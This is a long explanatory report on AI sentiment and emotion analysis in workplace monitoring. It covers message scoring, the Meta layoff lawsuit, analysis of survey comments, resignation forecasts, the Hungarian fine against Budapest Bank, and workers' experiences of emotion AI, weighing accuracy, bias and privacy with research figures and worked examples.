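Kak also warned that using AI to decide what counts as risky behaviour has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". She was speaking about such software in general, not about Aware. In response to concerns about the eDiscovery tool, Schumann said that Slack, Teams and other platforms already have a similar but basic search function. They do, but a person has to start each search and choose what to look for, whereas Aware's models scored messages continuously.

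The evidence that monitored staff write differently is mostly self-reported. *Personal Productivity and Well-being* (2021), a review of research on remote work, reports that written records made some employees more hesitant to ask questions that might look stupid. When they did ask, they sometimes spent a long time on the wording, both to be clear and to look good. One worker said they were less likely to ask at all because chats are recorded and phoning takes more effort. These employees were worried about leaving a record, not about sentiment scores, but scoring gives them another reason to be careful.

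*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study of union organising among technology workers, found that workers kept using Slack to organise even though employers could use it to watch them. One became more comfortable supporting the union after seeing colleagues do so openly on Slack. Others used emoji to mock management messages they couldn't reply to in writing. A sentiment tool could easily count a sarcastic row of hearts as approval.

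None of this research compares the same people's messages before and after an employer introduced scoring, so the size of the effect is unknown. But if unhappy employees write less, the average score rises. Suppose 80 employees average 0.50 and 20 unhappy ones average -0.40, for an overall average of 0.32. If half of the unhappy employees stop writing, the average on the dashboard rises to 0.40, even though nobody is happier.

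Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, another of Aware's competitors, distinguishes listening from monitoring in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). He describes listening as open and aggregated, with no penalties, and monitoring as often secret and punitive. He advises employers to show that they act on survey feedback before they collect anything passively. This advice is sensible, but the distinction is hard to maintain, because Granger also recommends combining comments with behavioural data to predict who will perform well or leave. Such a prediction can affect an individual even if the employer intends no penalty.

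### How a worker can contest a flag

Jutta Williams, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told CNBC that employees disciplined or dismissed over a message flagged by software cannot easily defend themselves without seeing all the data involved. "How do you face your accuser", she asked, when AI results are still hard to explain?

Schumann answered that none of Aware's models made decisions or recommendations about discipline. He said that a flag came with the full context and the policy it had triggered, and that the client's investigators decided what to do. Context does help an investigator see that a threat was a joke, but this answer doesn't address Williams's question about the employee. Her objection would be much weaker if employers gave the same material to the accused worker. The general notice of monitoring that some US states require does not include it.

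Even if people make every decision, the software determines whose messages they read. Suppose a company's staff send 1.2 million messages a day, of which 12 are real threats. A model that catches all 12 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,200 false positives a day, or 100 for each real threat. Gelman and colleagues warn that too many alerts can hide important signs. If the model wrongly flags messages in one dialect twice as often as in another, speakers of the first dialect will face twice as many needless investigations per harmless message.

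Employers can also base penalties on the number of flags a worker receives. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based on interviews with monitored workers, one participant described a three-strikes policy under which repeated flags led to disciplinary action, lost pay and the threat of dismissal. The study also found that staff were anxious because they did not know how the systems worked or how their employer used them. Some managers avoided telling staff about surveillance for fear of worrying them.

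### Software that looks for bullying managers

Monitoring can also protect workers. By July 2026, vendors including Smarsh and Global Relay were marketing language models that scan e-mails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment, according to *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (Dunham, 2026). The models analyze tone and context and look for patterns across many conversations. Such monitoring could help people who are afraid to report their manager.

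Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that software can track a manager's digital behaviour over several years and across many subordinates. It can also reveal how a manager treats one person in private while being pleasant to everyone else. But it has no record of what happens in person unless there is a transcript. He compared judging a manager this way to judging a film from a few scenes, since a harsh message may be a legitimate instruction or a joke between people who trust each other.

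Here the software may misread the manager. "Send me the file by five" might be an ordinary request from someone whose first language uses fewer polite phrases, while a native speaker can humiliate a subordinate in courteous English. A tool that relies too heavily on tone would flag the first manager and miss the second. To advises employers to use the results only to decide which cases a person should examine first. He also tells them to ask vendors for rates of false positives and missed cases, preferably verified by an outside party, and to compare performance across protected groups.

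Robert Hurley, a professor at Fordham University who studies trust in organisations, argues that employees who already trust their employer may believe the monitoring is for their benefit, but those who don't will see it as Big Brother. The tools may therefore be least welcome in the workplaces that need them most. Hurley thinks some monitoring is necessary anyway, because goodwill alone leaves misconduct unpunished. He recommends that senior leaders explain the system face to face and, ideally, that employees help to design it.

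### The lawsuit over monitoring at Meta

In April 2026, Meta was installing software that recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots on its US employees' computers. Meta said it would use the data to train AI agents and not in performance reviews, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The recording covered Gmail, and the chief technology officer told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop.

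On 13 July, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for redundancy in a round of about 8,000 job cuts sued the company. They allege that it ranked staff partly by a productivity score drawn from their messages, e-mails and other computer activity (Sellers, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, 2026). They also say Meta used "second brain" agents trained on employees' communications and documents. According to the complaint, an engineer announced the monitoring in an internal post that few people would notice, and at least some teams never saw a request for consent (The Next Web, *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, 2026).

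The reported allegations concern how much people did, not how positive they sounded. All 26 people had taken, requested or obtained approval for protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. Someone on leave sends few or no messages, so a score based on activity falls even if the software classifies every message correctly. Leave can also distort a sentiment score, because one misclassified message can considerably change the average of someone who has just returned and written only five messages.

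Meta denies the claims. One of its personnel directors told the court in a declaration that business leaders chose whom to dismiss, using neutral criteria such as job level and past performance ratings, and that AI made none of the selections. In July, Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals while the dispute went to private arbitration, but found that the case raised "serious questions". On 24 August, he said he was not convinced, on the evidence so far, that the employees were likely to win. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the employees could ask in arbitration for an independent audit of Meta's decisions.

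The employees face the problem that Williams described. Orrick wrote that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (quoted in Reuters, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, 2026). Arbitration might give them access to Meta's records, but it is confidential, so if one employee proved that a message-reading system was discriminatory, colleagues it had also scored might never find out.

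## Survey comments and predictions of who will resign

Software can also turn thousands of staff-survey comments into a report on job satisfaction, but its scores match the writers' numerical ratings only moderately, and dissatisfied staff are more likely to comment. Some employers want to predict who will resign. In a study of 866 managers' e-mail, adding language scores did not measurably improve predictions based on the managers' pattern of contacts.

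### From comments to a satisfaction report

In *Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis for Open-Ended HR Survey Responses*, Rink, Meijdam and Graus (2024) describe each step of the analysis at Randstad, a Dutch staffing company. They first removed answers shorter than about ten words, because these often lacked context, and answers longer than 512 characters. This makes the analysis easier, but it would also discard clear complaints such as "Pay is too low." A program then replaced names and addresses with placeholders, but people who checked the results found 28 names it had missed.

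The researchers then looked for themes. The software kept only nouns and verbs, gave more weight to words distinctive of an answer, and sorted answers with similar words into six clusters. The researchers read the clusters and named them salary, schedule, contact, communication, personal attention and agreements. When annotators later read 1,458 answers, 376, about a quarter, fitted none of the six themes, so a report organised by these themes would leave them out.

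Three annotators read each answer and marked every theme in it as positive or negative. In 206 cases all three chose different labels, and a fourth person decided. The researchers dropped 42 answers that were neutral or contradictory about a theme. They then used the labels to train a Dutch language model to find the themes in an answer and score the sentiment of each one separately.

The model's best F1 score was 0.89 for sentiment but only 0.61 for themes. It was therefore more likely to assign a complaint to the wrong theme, or to none, than to classify it as praise.

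In the last step, the software averages the comments by team, and complaints filed under the wrong topic can mislead a manager. Suppose a team writes 12 comments about its schedule, nine of them negative, and four about salary, one of them negative. If each positive comment counts as +1 and each negative one as -1, the schedule averages -0.50 and salary +0.50. If the software files three of the schedule complaints under salary, the schedule rises to -0.33 and salary falls to -0.14. The manager now sees a pay problem that does not exist, and the team's overall average doesn't reveal the error because it is still -0.25.

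Gallup's *Text Analytics Tab*, a help page for the polling company's survey product, describes a report that sorts comments into positive, negative, neutral and mixed groups. The mixed group at least lets a manager see that a comment such as "The workload is insane but my team is great" contains two opinions. The report also includes AI-written summaries and key topics.

Employers may no longer need to label their own examples to sort comments by theme. Perrotta (2025), in *From Bow To Llms*, tested several methods on about 5,000 employee narratives covering 21 aspects of work. A language model given instructions but no training examples performed well, and adding three to 12 examples barely helped. The wording of the survey question still matters. Speer, Perrotta and colleagues (2022), in *Turning words into numbers*, built software to score 28 work attitudes and found its valence scores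 more valid when the answer was about the attitude being scored. A score for "trust in management" is therefore likely to be less valid if the survey only asked, "Any other comments?"

### How well comment scores match ratings

In *The promise of open survey questions*, Wijngaards, Burger and van Exel (2019) asked 997 workers in the United States and Britain to rate their job satisfaction from 0 to 10. The workers also described their jobs in their own words (48 on average) and listed three to five adjectives for them. Three people and three word-list programs then scored the text. The table shows how closely each set of scores correlated with the ratings.

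| Scorer | Free description | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| SentiStrength | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| SentimentR | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| LIWC 2015 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The human readers' scores for the free descriptions accounted for about 53% of the variation in the ratings (0.73 squared), while the best program's scores accounted for 21%. The programs therefore missed much of the information in the text. They came close to the human readers on adjectives, which involve almost no grammar, but even single words can mislead. "Challenging" appeared 103 times in the adjectives of 562 satisfied workers and 16 times in those of 193 dissatisfied workers, so it was more common among the satisfied ones.

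The programs also disagreed with each other. After the researchers converted all scores to a five-point scale, the free descriptions averaged 4.21 (positive) according to LIWC, 2.81 (slightly negative) according to SentimentR, and 3.35 according to human readers. Some of this gap may come from the conversion, but an employer that changed programs between two surveys could record a sharp drop in morale even if staff felt the same.

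Trends are also unreliable. When 116 of the workers answered again 15 months later, the correlation between scores for their first and second descriptions was 0.54 for human readers and averaged only 0.26 for the programs. People's feelings about their jobs had changed in the meantime, but both correlations come from the same texts, so the difference between them is mostly noise from the software. A manager who acts on one person's falling comment score may be reacting to that noise.

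Language models may predict ratings more closely, though the evidence comes from customers rather than employees. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 used comments from 9,977 baseball fans to predict how each had rated the day from 0 to 10. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, but overall the predictions averaged about a point too low. One fan rated the day 10, and the model predicted 5.

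Even when software understands a comment correctly, the comment may not reflect the employee's overall satisfaction. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of customer-support conversations, cites earlier research showing that an open question brings to mind whatever is recent, concrete and striking, while a rating scale prompts an overall judgement. An employee who loves the job and rates it 9 may still use the comment box to complain about the car park. That comment is useful feedback about the car park but a poor measure of the employee's satisfaction. For this reason, *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) warns against treating the ratio of positive to negative comments as a satisfaction score.

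### Who writes comments and who stays silent

Borg and Zuell (2012), in *Write‐in comments in employee surveys*, analysed about 75,000 comments from a survey of a multinational technology company. About 40% of respondents commented, and most comments were negative. Staff with low job satisfaction were more likely to comment, and their comments were longer and more negative.

Culture Amp, which sells survey software, reports a similar pattern among its clients. Only about 6% of people add a comment to a rating question, and those who disagree with the statement are eight times as likely to comment. An open question such as "What's one thing we're doing great here?" gets answers from around 60%. The wording therefore affects who replies and how positive the replies are.

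Survey comments can overstate unhappiness if unhappy staff are more likely to write them. Suppose a department has 80 contented members and 20 unhappy ones. If 20% of the contented staff and 60% of the unhappy staff comment, the report will contain 16 comments from contented people and 12 from unhappy ones. Unhappy staff would then write 43% of the comments despite being 20% of the department. Scoring every comment correctly would not fix this, but the employer could compare the commenters' ratings with everyone else's to see how unrepresentative the commenters are.

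Gilles, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Joint analyses of open comments and quantitative data*, compared survey respondents who wrote comments with those who did not at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. Of the hospital's 10,838 staff, 4,978 answered the survey, and 1,067 of those wrote a comment. Commenters rated their job satisfaction at 6.1 out of 10 on average, against 6.9 for other respondents. The researchers considered this difference moderate and most of the others small.

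The hospital's comments came from about one employee in ten. Logistics workers were 10.3% of the staff but only 6.4% of the people whose comments the researchers analysed. This was about 6% of all logistics workers, compared with 10% of nurses and other care staff. Logistics workers may have had less time or less access to a computer, or found writing harder, so their low response doesn't show that they were content. A report based on the comments would reflect nurses' problems better than theirs, and software that misreads second-language writing could distort the few comments they did send.

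### Forecasting resignations from managers' e-mail

Forecasting resignations is harder than describing satisfaction because it requires predicting what an individual will do. In *Forecasting Managerial Turnover through E-Mail Based Social Network Analysis*, Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues (2017) analysed 18 months of e-mail from 866 managers at a services company with more than 65,000 employees in 25 countries. During that time, 111 of the managers resigned. A strength of the study is that it uses actual departures, while many studies ask people whether they intend to leave.

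The researchers measured each manager's place in the e-mail network. The most important measure was closeness, which is higher when fewer steps separate a manager from everyone else. Someone the manager e-mails directly is one step away, and someone reachable only through that person is two steps away. The researchers also recorded response times and "nudges", the number of messages it took to get a reply.

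For confidentiality reasons, the researchers analysed only the language of subject lines. A classifier trained on Twitter posts gave each one a valence score from 0 to 1. The forecasting models used "emotionality", which measures how much sentiment fluctuates, and "complexity", which rises with the use of rare words. A manager whose subject lines were all equally gloomy would have low emotionality, and the models did not use average valence, so the study did not test whether gloomier managers are more likely to leave.

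The table shows how well different kinds of information separated managers who left from those who stayed. A fit of 0 means the model does no better than one that gives every manager the same risk of leaving.

| Information in the model | Fit |
|---|---|
| Emotionality and complexity of language | 0.006 |
| Rank, tenure and time since last promotion | 0.007 |
| Nudges and response times | 0.036 |
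| Closeness | 0.283 |
| Closeness, nudges, tenure, time since promotion, rank and emotionality | 0.323 |
| The same without rank and emotionality | 0.323 |

Closeness accounted for most of the model's predictive power, and it was lower among people who left. Emotionality was statistically significant in the model that contained only language, but not once the researchers added the other signals. Removing both emotionality and rank did not change the model's fit. An employer with these data could have left out the language scores, along with any bias in them, without measurably worsening the fit.

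In the paper's published results, emotionality was slightly lower in leavers' e-mails, and complexity had no significant effect. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes leavers' e-mails as more emotional and calls complexity a good predictor.

However, this was a weak test of language. Gloor and colleagues checked how well subject lines represent whole messages, using a public archive of e-mails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The correlation between the sentiment of subject lines and that of full messages was only 0.25. Full messages might have predicted more, but reading them would have been more intrusive.

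The closeness result also calls for caution. The researchers fitted their models to the same 866 managers whose departures they were explaining. They did not report testing the method on other managers, or how many people it would have wrongly flagged as likely to leave. If the network covered all 18 months for everyone, managers who left early also had less time to build contacts, so some of the difference could be an effect of leaving rather than a sign that they would leave.

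An alert for low closeness might also stop flagging some people just as they decide to go. Managers at this company had to give three months' notice, so the researchers looked for changes in the fifth and fourth months before departure, shortly before leavers gave notice. In those months, leavers' closeness rose above their own earlier level, and they contacted more people directly.

Like the productivity score alleged in the Meta lawsuit, a score based on contacts could count against people returning from leave, as well as part-time staff. The company did not give the researchers the managers' age or gender, so they could not check whether errors differed by either. Gloor and colleagues advise employers not to target individuals whose e-mail patterns look unusual, and suggest that managers use the results to reflect on their own communication.

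### What public employer reviews add

Sites such as Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously, include reviews from those who have already left. *Job Satisfaction and Employee Turnover Determinants in High Contact Services* (Stamolampros, Korfiatis and colleagues, 2019) analysed 297,933 Glassdoor reviews of 11,975 American tourism and hospitality firms. Leadership and company values best predicted how satisfied reviewers were, but career progression was critical to whether they had left. Each extra point in the career progression rating was associated with a 14.87% lower likelihood of leaving.

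That figure comes from numerical ratings, not sentiment scores, although the researchers also analysed the text to find topics that the ratings did not cover. It does not prove that better prospects would have kept people, because someone who has left may judge the firm's prospects more harshly in hindsight. But research of this kind points to a cause that an employer can address for everyone, without guessing which employee is about to leave.

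Reviewers are no more representative than survey commenters. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023) notes that reviews are voluntary and that non-disclosure agreements prevent some employees from writing them. The site's rules also matter. *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews* (Martirosvan and Kamdar, 2025) compared Glassdoor with Blind, which requires reviewers to have a work e-mail address. Five-star reviews made up 37.7% of reviews on Glassdoor and 22.0% on Blind.

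For Amazon alone, the shares were 35.3% and 10.3%, so differences between employers do not fully explain the gap, though Blind's users may still differ from Glassdoor's in other ways. Martirosvan and Kamdar also cite a newspaper investigation that found several companies had boosted their Glassdoor ratings by asking enthusiastic employees for reviews. Because internal survey comments lean negative and Glassdoor ratings lean positive, an employer that compares its own survey comments with a competitor's Glassdoor reviews will probably think its staff are unhappier than they are.

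### Forecasts by language models

*Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) reports that a retrained GPT-3.5 beat seven older methods at predicting which employees would leave. Of the employees it flagged, 91% had left, and it flagged 94% of those who had left. The test used personnel records that IBM's data scientists had invented for demonstration purposes. The result shows that the model can learn the patterns in an artificial dataset, and those patterns may be much tidier than the ones in a real workforce. The test used no messages, so it did not examine the paper's suggestion that such models can pick up subtle cues in employees' communications.

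An employer can now also describe a person to a general-purpose model and ask whether they will resign. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether models' explanations help people predict their behaviour, includes an example. The profile described a married woman aged 31 to 40 with a degree, a low-paid entry-level sales job and at most two years at the company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay in a junior job for someone of her age and education.

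Her sex and marital status appear in neither of these reasons, but they could still have influenced the prediction. An employer could check with a paired test, by changing "female" to "male" or "married" to "single" and asking again. It could also leave both details out. Age is harder to remove, because an employee's education and job history can reveal it.

### When one group gets more false alarms

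A forecast can identify who will resign equally well in two groups and still treat the groups unequally. Suppose a company has two groups of 500 employees, and 50 people in each group will resign.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future leavers whom the tool flags | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Stayers whom the tool wrongly flags | 45 of 450 (10%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Total flags | 75 | 120 |
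| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 25% |

A vendor could truthfully say that its tool finds 60% of leavers in both groups. It could also report that 31% of all flags are correct, which hides the difference between 40% in one group and 25% in the other. Overall accuracy would be even less informative. The tool classifies 82.5% of the 1,000 employees correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 90% correctly.

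Software might wrongly flag more people in one group as likely to resign because it scores their comments too low, or because they have fewer e-mail contacts. An employer can't check for this without knowing which group each employee belongs to, and researchers often lack that information. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that many studies of employee data do not discuss gender or racial diversity, which makes it hard to test their forecasts for fairness.

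The harm depends on what the employer does with a flag. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) points out that personnel departments can use forecasts either to prevent a departure or to prepare for it. If the company tries to prevent departures by offering pay rises, 90 people in group B and 45 in group A get a rise although they would have stayed without one. The error costs the company money and favours group B. Unflagged colleagues lose out because they do the same work for less pay. They include the 20 future leavers in each group whom the tool missed.

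If managers prepare for departures by promoting someone else, the same error harms group B. Ninety of its loyal members could miss a promotion, twice as many as in group A. Few would discover why, since a manager can say that another candidate was stronger.

The company's response can also distort its later checks on the tool. If 30 of the 90 wrongly flagged people in group B resign because they were passed over after being flagged, the company will count 60 correct flags out of 120, and the tool will seem to be right 50% of the time instead of 25%. Pay rises have the opposite effect, because someone who would have left but stays after a pay rise will look like a false positive. A company can avoid both problems by recording the forecasts for a year without showing them to managers, then comparing them with who left.

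### Whether workplace data can replace surveys

Practitioners disagree about how much longer employers will need to ask staff for their views. Green interviewed three of them for *Employee listening* (October 2026). Anna Tavis, who heads a department of human capital management at New York University, expects data from collaboration tools to replace much of what surveys do now. She called surveys one-time snapshots of opinion that are "very inaccurate". She also argued that combined data let employers check whether engaged employees are productive.

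Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research organisation, answered that data from Slack and similar tools can show a pattern but not the reason for it. If resignations rise from 8% to 10%, she said, a company cannot tell whether one bad manager is responsible until it asks people whether they plan to stay, and why. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly said that a sudden drop in a team's mood could come from workload, a manager or a reorganisation. She recommends both analysing such data and asking employees directly, partly because employees benefit from being asked.

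The e-mail study partly supports both positions. Tavis is right that behaviour can provide information that is hard to get from a questionnaire, since closeness distinguished leavers from stayers far better than tenure or time since promotion did. But Gloor and colleagues could only speculate about why leavers' closeness rose before they resigned. The managers might have been looking for another job inside the company, trying to part on good terms or seeking reassurance. An employer would respond differently to each of these reasons, and asking the managers is the simplest way to learn which one applies.

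Surveys achieve little if employers don't act on the results. Green cites Qualtrics research, as reported by another company called Oak, in which 48% of employees without management duties had seen positive changes from their feedback, down four points from 2025. In a Perceptyx study, 71% of employees said their organisation shared survey results, 59% said it made action plans and 51% said improvements followed. Qualtrics and Perceptyx both sell employee-listening products, so they have an interest in persuading employers to do more with feedback. The figures also reflect only what employees noticed, and their employers may have done more.

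An employer that ignores survey answers can just as easily ignore a mood chart, so these figures do not support passive listening. Erickson's first rule for surveys is not to ask about anything the employer is unwilling to change.

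## Budapest Bank and the scoring of emotion in customer calls

In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) over software that guessed callers' emotions from recordings of their calls. The bank had not told customers about the analysis and gave them no way to object. It also used the results to rate the staff who answered the phones. In the United States, workers whose employers use similar tools say that having to keep sounding cheerful for the software is tiring, even when it scores them correctly.

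### What the bank did with its recordings

The authority learned of the software while handling another case and opened an investigation in 2021. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published the authority's summary of the decision as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional state. It stored the results with the recordings for 45 days and ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees then chose which callers customer service would ring back to ask what was wrong.

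A ranked list always has someone at the top, even after a day when nobody was angry. Such a mistake does little harm to a customer, who perhaps gets one puzzling phone call, but it can do more to the employee who took the original call. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the bank also used the results to judge how well these employees worked, make them more efficient, check call quality and prevent complaints.

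The authority's summary covers only the customers' side, so it does not show how much the results counted in employees' ratings or what staff knew about them. If a bank rated its agents by how angry their callers sounded, an agent who dealt with blocked cards all day would look worse than one who dealt with changes of address.

### How a voice becomes an emotion score

A text scorer would give "I've been waiting for forty minutes" the same score whether the caller sighed or shouted it, but voice software measures the difference. A typical program cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the pitch and volume of each. It then summarises the whole sentence or call, for example by the average pitch, how much the pitch varies, the number of syllables per second, and the number and length of pauses. A classifier trained on recordings people have labelled uses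 these measurements to assign an emotion or a score.

The measurements can have causes other than emotion. A caller may speak loudly because they are angry, on a train or hard of hearing. Long pauses can come from sadness, looking for a document or searching for a word in a second language. A loud, fast voice can also express delight, so the sound alone may show that a caller is agitated but not whether the agitation is pleasant. The caller's words can help settle that, which is one reason to combine a voice score with keywords, as the bank did.

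### How well the sound indicates the feeling

Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, cite a study that classified emotions in speech with 72%, 86% and 77% accuracy on three standard collections of recordings. Accuracy on real calls is likely to be lower, because researchers usually test such software on recordings held back from the collection that trained it, and some collections use actors or prompt people to feel an emotion. As with text, the "correct" answers are labels chosen by people, so software can score well by repeating the listeners' mistakes. Boyd and Andalibi also cite a study of emotion recognition in use at work, where accuracy suffered and adding information about the context did not sufficiently fix the problem.

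Even an accuracy of 77% would produce many false positives. Suppose the software classifies 77% of angry callers and 77% of calm callers correctly, and 100 of a day's 1,000 callers are angry. It will flag 77 angry callers and 207 calm ones, so only 27% of the flags will be right. A bank that rang only the people at the top of the list would probably do better, because the clearest cases should be there, but an employer that averaged the flags for each agent would include all the mistakes.

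The evidence on differences between groups is thinner. Boyd and Andalibi cite research that found racial and gender bias in automatic speech analysis, but they give no error rates by accent, first language or disability. There are reasons to expect such differences. Trust for London's *Data on our minds*, a summary of research on emotion tracking at work, points out that people's physical responses to emotions differ and that people often feel an emotion without showing it. Someone who stammers will pause more often than most speakers in a training set. Women's voices are higher on average, so a program that treated high pitch as a sign of stress, without adjusting for the speaker, would flag more women.

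Comparing each person's voice with their own usual voice would remove a constant difference of this kind. This is easier with staff than with customers, since an employer may have hundreds of hours of an agent's speech but only one call from a customer. The scores would still be wrong when an agent has a cold or starts a medicine that slows their speech. The risk is separate from the fault in Intuit's script-following software, because a tone score can be wrong even when speech recognition gets every word right.

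### The bank's defence and the breaches

The authority judged the bank under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A company can process such data without consent if it needs the data to pursue a legitimate interest and that interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The bank had written one assessment of its legitimate interest and another of the software's impact. In the second, it acknowledged that the analysis used AI and posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights.

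The authority found that neither document did anything to reduce that risk. The safeguards they listed, telling customers and letting them object, did not exist in practice, and the bank had gone ahead knowing this. Lewis Silkin (2022), another law firm, reports that the bank said it didn't tell customers about the AI because doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long. This is a weak excuse, because "We use software to estimate callers' mood" takes about four seconds to say, and the bank could have put the details on its website.

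The table lists the articles of the GDPR that the bank breached.

| Articles | What they require |
|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) and 6(1) | Process data lawfully, fairly and openly, on one of the legal grounds the GDPR recognises |
| 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Use data only for the purpose for which the company collected it, or a compatible one |
| 12(1) and 13 | Tell people clearly what happens to their data |
| 21(1) and 21(2) | Let people object |
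| 24(1), 25(1) and 25(2) | Take suitable measures to comply, and build data protection into the system and its default settings |

Besides fining the bank, the authority ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if that processing complied with the GDPR. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online database, ranks the fine first of 75 in Hungary but 216th of 3,051 overall.

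The authority classed the analysis as profiling, although employees decided which customers to call. The law firm Lewis Silkin found this "slightly concerning" and linked it to Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means. But the official list of breaches does not include Article 22, and the GDPR defines profiling as the automated evaluation of a person, whoever makes the decision afterwards. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules on profiling by having a manager read the scores before acting on them.

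The list also omits Article 9, which gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. A tool that guesses a known caller's mood does not use the voice to identify them, so emotion scores can fall outside this protection even though many people regard them as intimate.

The authority warned that AI results are hard to verify and may be biased, but it did not need proof that the software had misjudged anyone to find breaches. People who cannot obtain error rates can therefore still use data protection law. The law's protection is limited, though, since an employer could explain its software, offer a way to object and still use scores that are less accurate for some accents. The EU later banned most uses of emotion recognition at work outright.

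### Emotional labour

Many jobs require people to show feelings they may not have. A call-centre agent apologises warmly to a customer who has just insulted them, and a nurse stays calm when a patient panics. In 1979, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this "emotional labour". Some workers change only their expression or voice (surface acting), while others try to make themselves feel what the job demands (deep acting). Both take effort, and research has linked emotional labour to stress, burnout and lower job satisfaction.

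Emotion scoring can add to this work. A supervisor might listen to a few of an agent's calls each month, but software can check all of them, including those taken after a bad night. The agent then has to satisfy the software as well as the customer, and the software may reward the wrong behaviour. Boyd and Andalibi give the example of an agent who sympathises with a frustrated customer. The customer may find this helpful, but software could classify the agent's tone as negative.

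Some systems would also give the best agents harder work. One patent application that Boyd and Andalibi describe distributes calls according to agents' recorded skills, so someone who is good with angry callers could get more of them. Suppose every agent's calls score 0.70 on average with ordinary callers and 0.40 with angry ones. An agent with 20% angry callers averages 0.64. If the system raises that share to 50%, the average drops to 0.55, even though the agent handles each kind of call as well as before. Comparing agents only on similar calls would fix this, but the software would have to classify callers' moods correctly.

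### What monitored workers describe

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six, including three customer service representatives, knew that their employers used emotion recognition on them. The other nine imagined it being added to monitoring they were already under, such as security cameras. To avoid leading participants, the interviewers did not say "AI" or "surveillance" unless the participant used the word first.

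One customer service representative said that if she did not sound "perky enough" during a call, the system prompted her to smile more. One teacher's employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, used the results to coach teachers, and warned that those who did not express themselves in the right way might not be rehired. The teacher lowered her tone and controlled her expression, partly to keep her disagreement with a lesson plan private. She said she felt unable even to have negative feelings at work, let alone show them.

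Two Black women, a customer service representative and a healthcare aide, described staying positive with customers or patients who insulted them because of their race, while software monitored whether they succeeded. Workers who face such insults have more to suppress than colleagues who don't, so a rule that everyone must sound cheerful demands more of them, even if the software is accurate.

The scores also affected people's standing. A call-centre worker said managers began to doubt a colleague's ability to do the job after a review combining video-based emotion tracking with other data suggested the colleague was dissatisfied. The healthcare aide described a pregnant co-worker who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain the negative emotions the software had detected. Her employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. These are second-hand accounts of single cases,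 and the employers' versions may differ.

The call-centre worker was the only one of the six whose employer had asked for consent. He said everyone signed because they would otherwise lose their jobs, and one colleague who refused had to leave. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if a person gives it freely, so these signatures would probably not qualify.

Some participants saw benefits in the technology. A team leader at a factory with dangerous machinery thought it could prevent accidents by detecting tiredness. She still worried that it would misread her, because people often think she looks upset when she is happy and she expected software to make the same mistake. An audit manager said emotion data could help an employer "build a case" against someone it wanted to dismiss but had no documented reason to. She considered this a benefit and was thinking of women whose emotions she found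 excessive. Other participants feared a similar use of the data.

The fifteen interviews show how the harm can happen, though they cannot show how common it is. In several of the accounts, the harm did not depend on a wrong score. The pregnant worker's negative emotions, for example, were apparently real.

### What people expect from such tools

*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, a larger study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analysed written answers from 395 American adults who might one day be subject to the technology. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be with 28 scenarios in which an employer inferred emotions from speech and writing or from images, for purposes such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described any benefits and concerns in their own words. The table shows some of the themes they raised.

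| Expected benefit | Share | Expected harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support or awareness of wellbeing | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Earlier detection of health problems | 15.9% | Wrong conclusions that the employer accepts | 36.0% |
| Better management of work and performance | 15.4% | Unfair decisions on dismissal, promotion or benefits | 33.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% | Bias against marginalised groups | 15.9% |
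| Less biased judgements | 3.0% | Worse performance at work | 8.1% |

About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, even though the scenarios had just suggested several benefits and no harms. The percentages count only people who thought to mention a theme, so the 15.9% for bias doesn't mean that everyone else expected fair treatment. They also don't represent the country, because the researchers started with 289 people from a sample matched to the US population by age, sex and race, and added 106 people who were of colour, were transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness.

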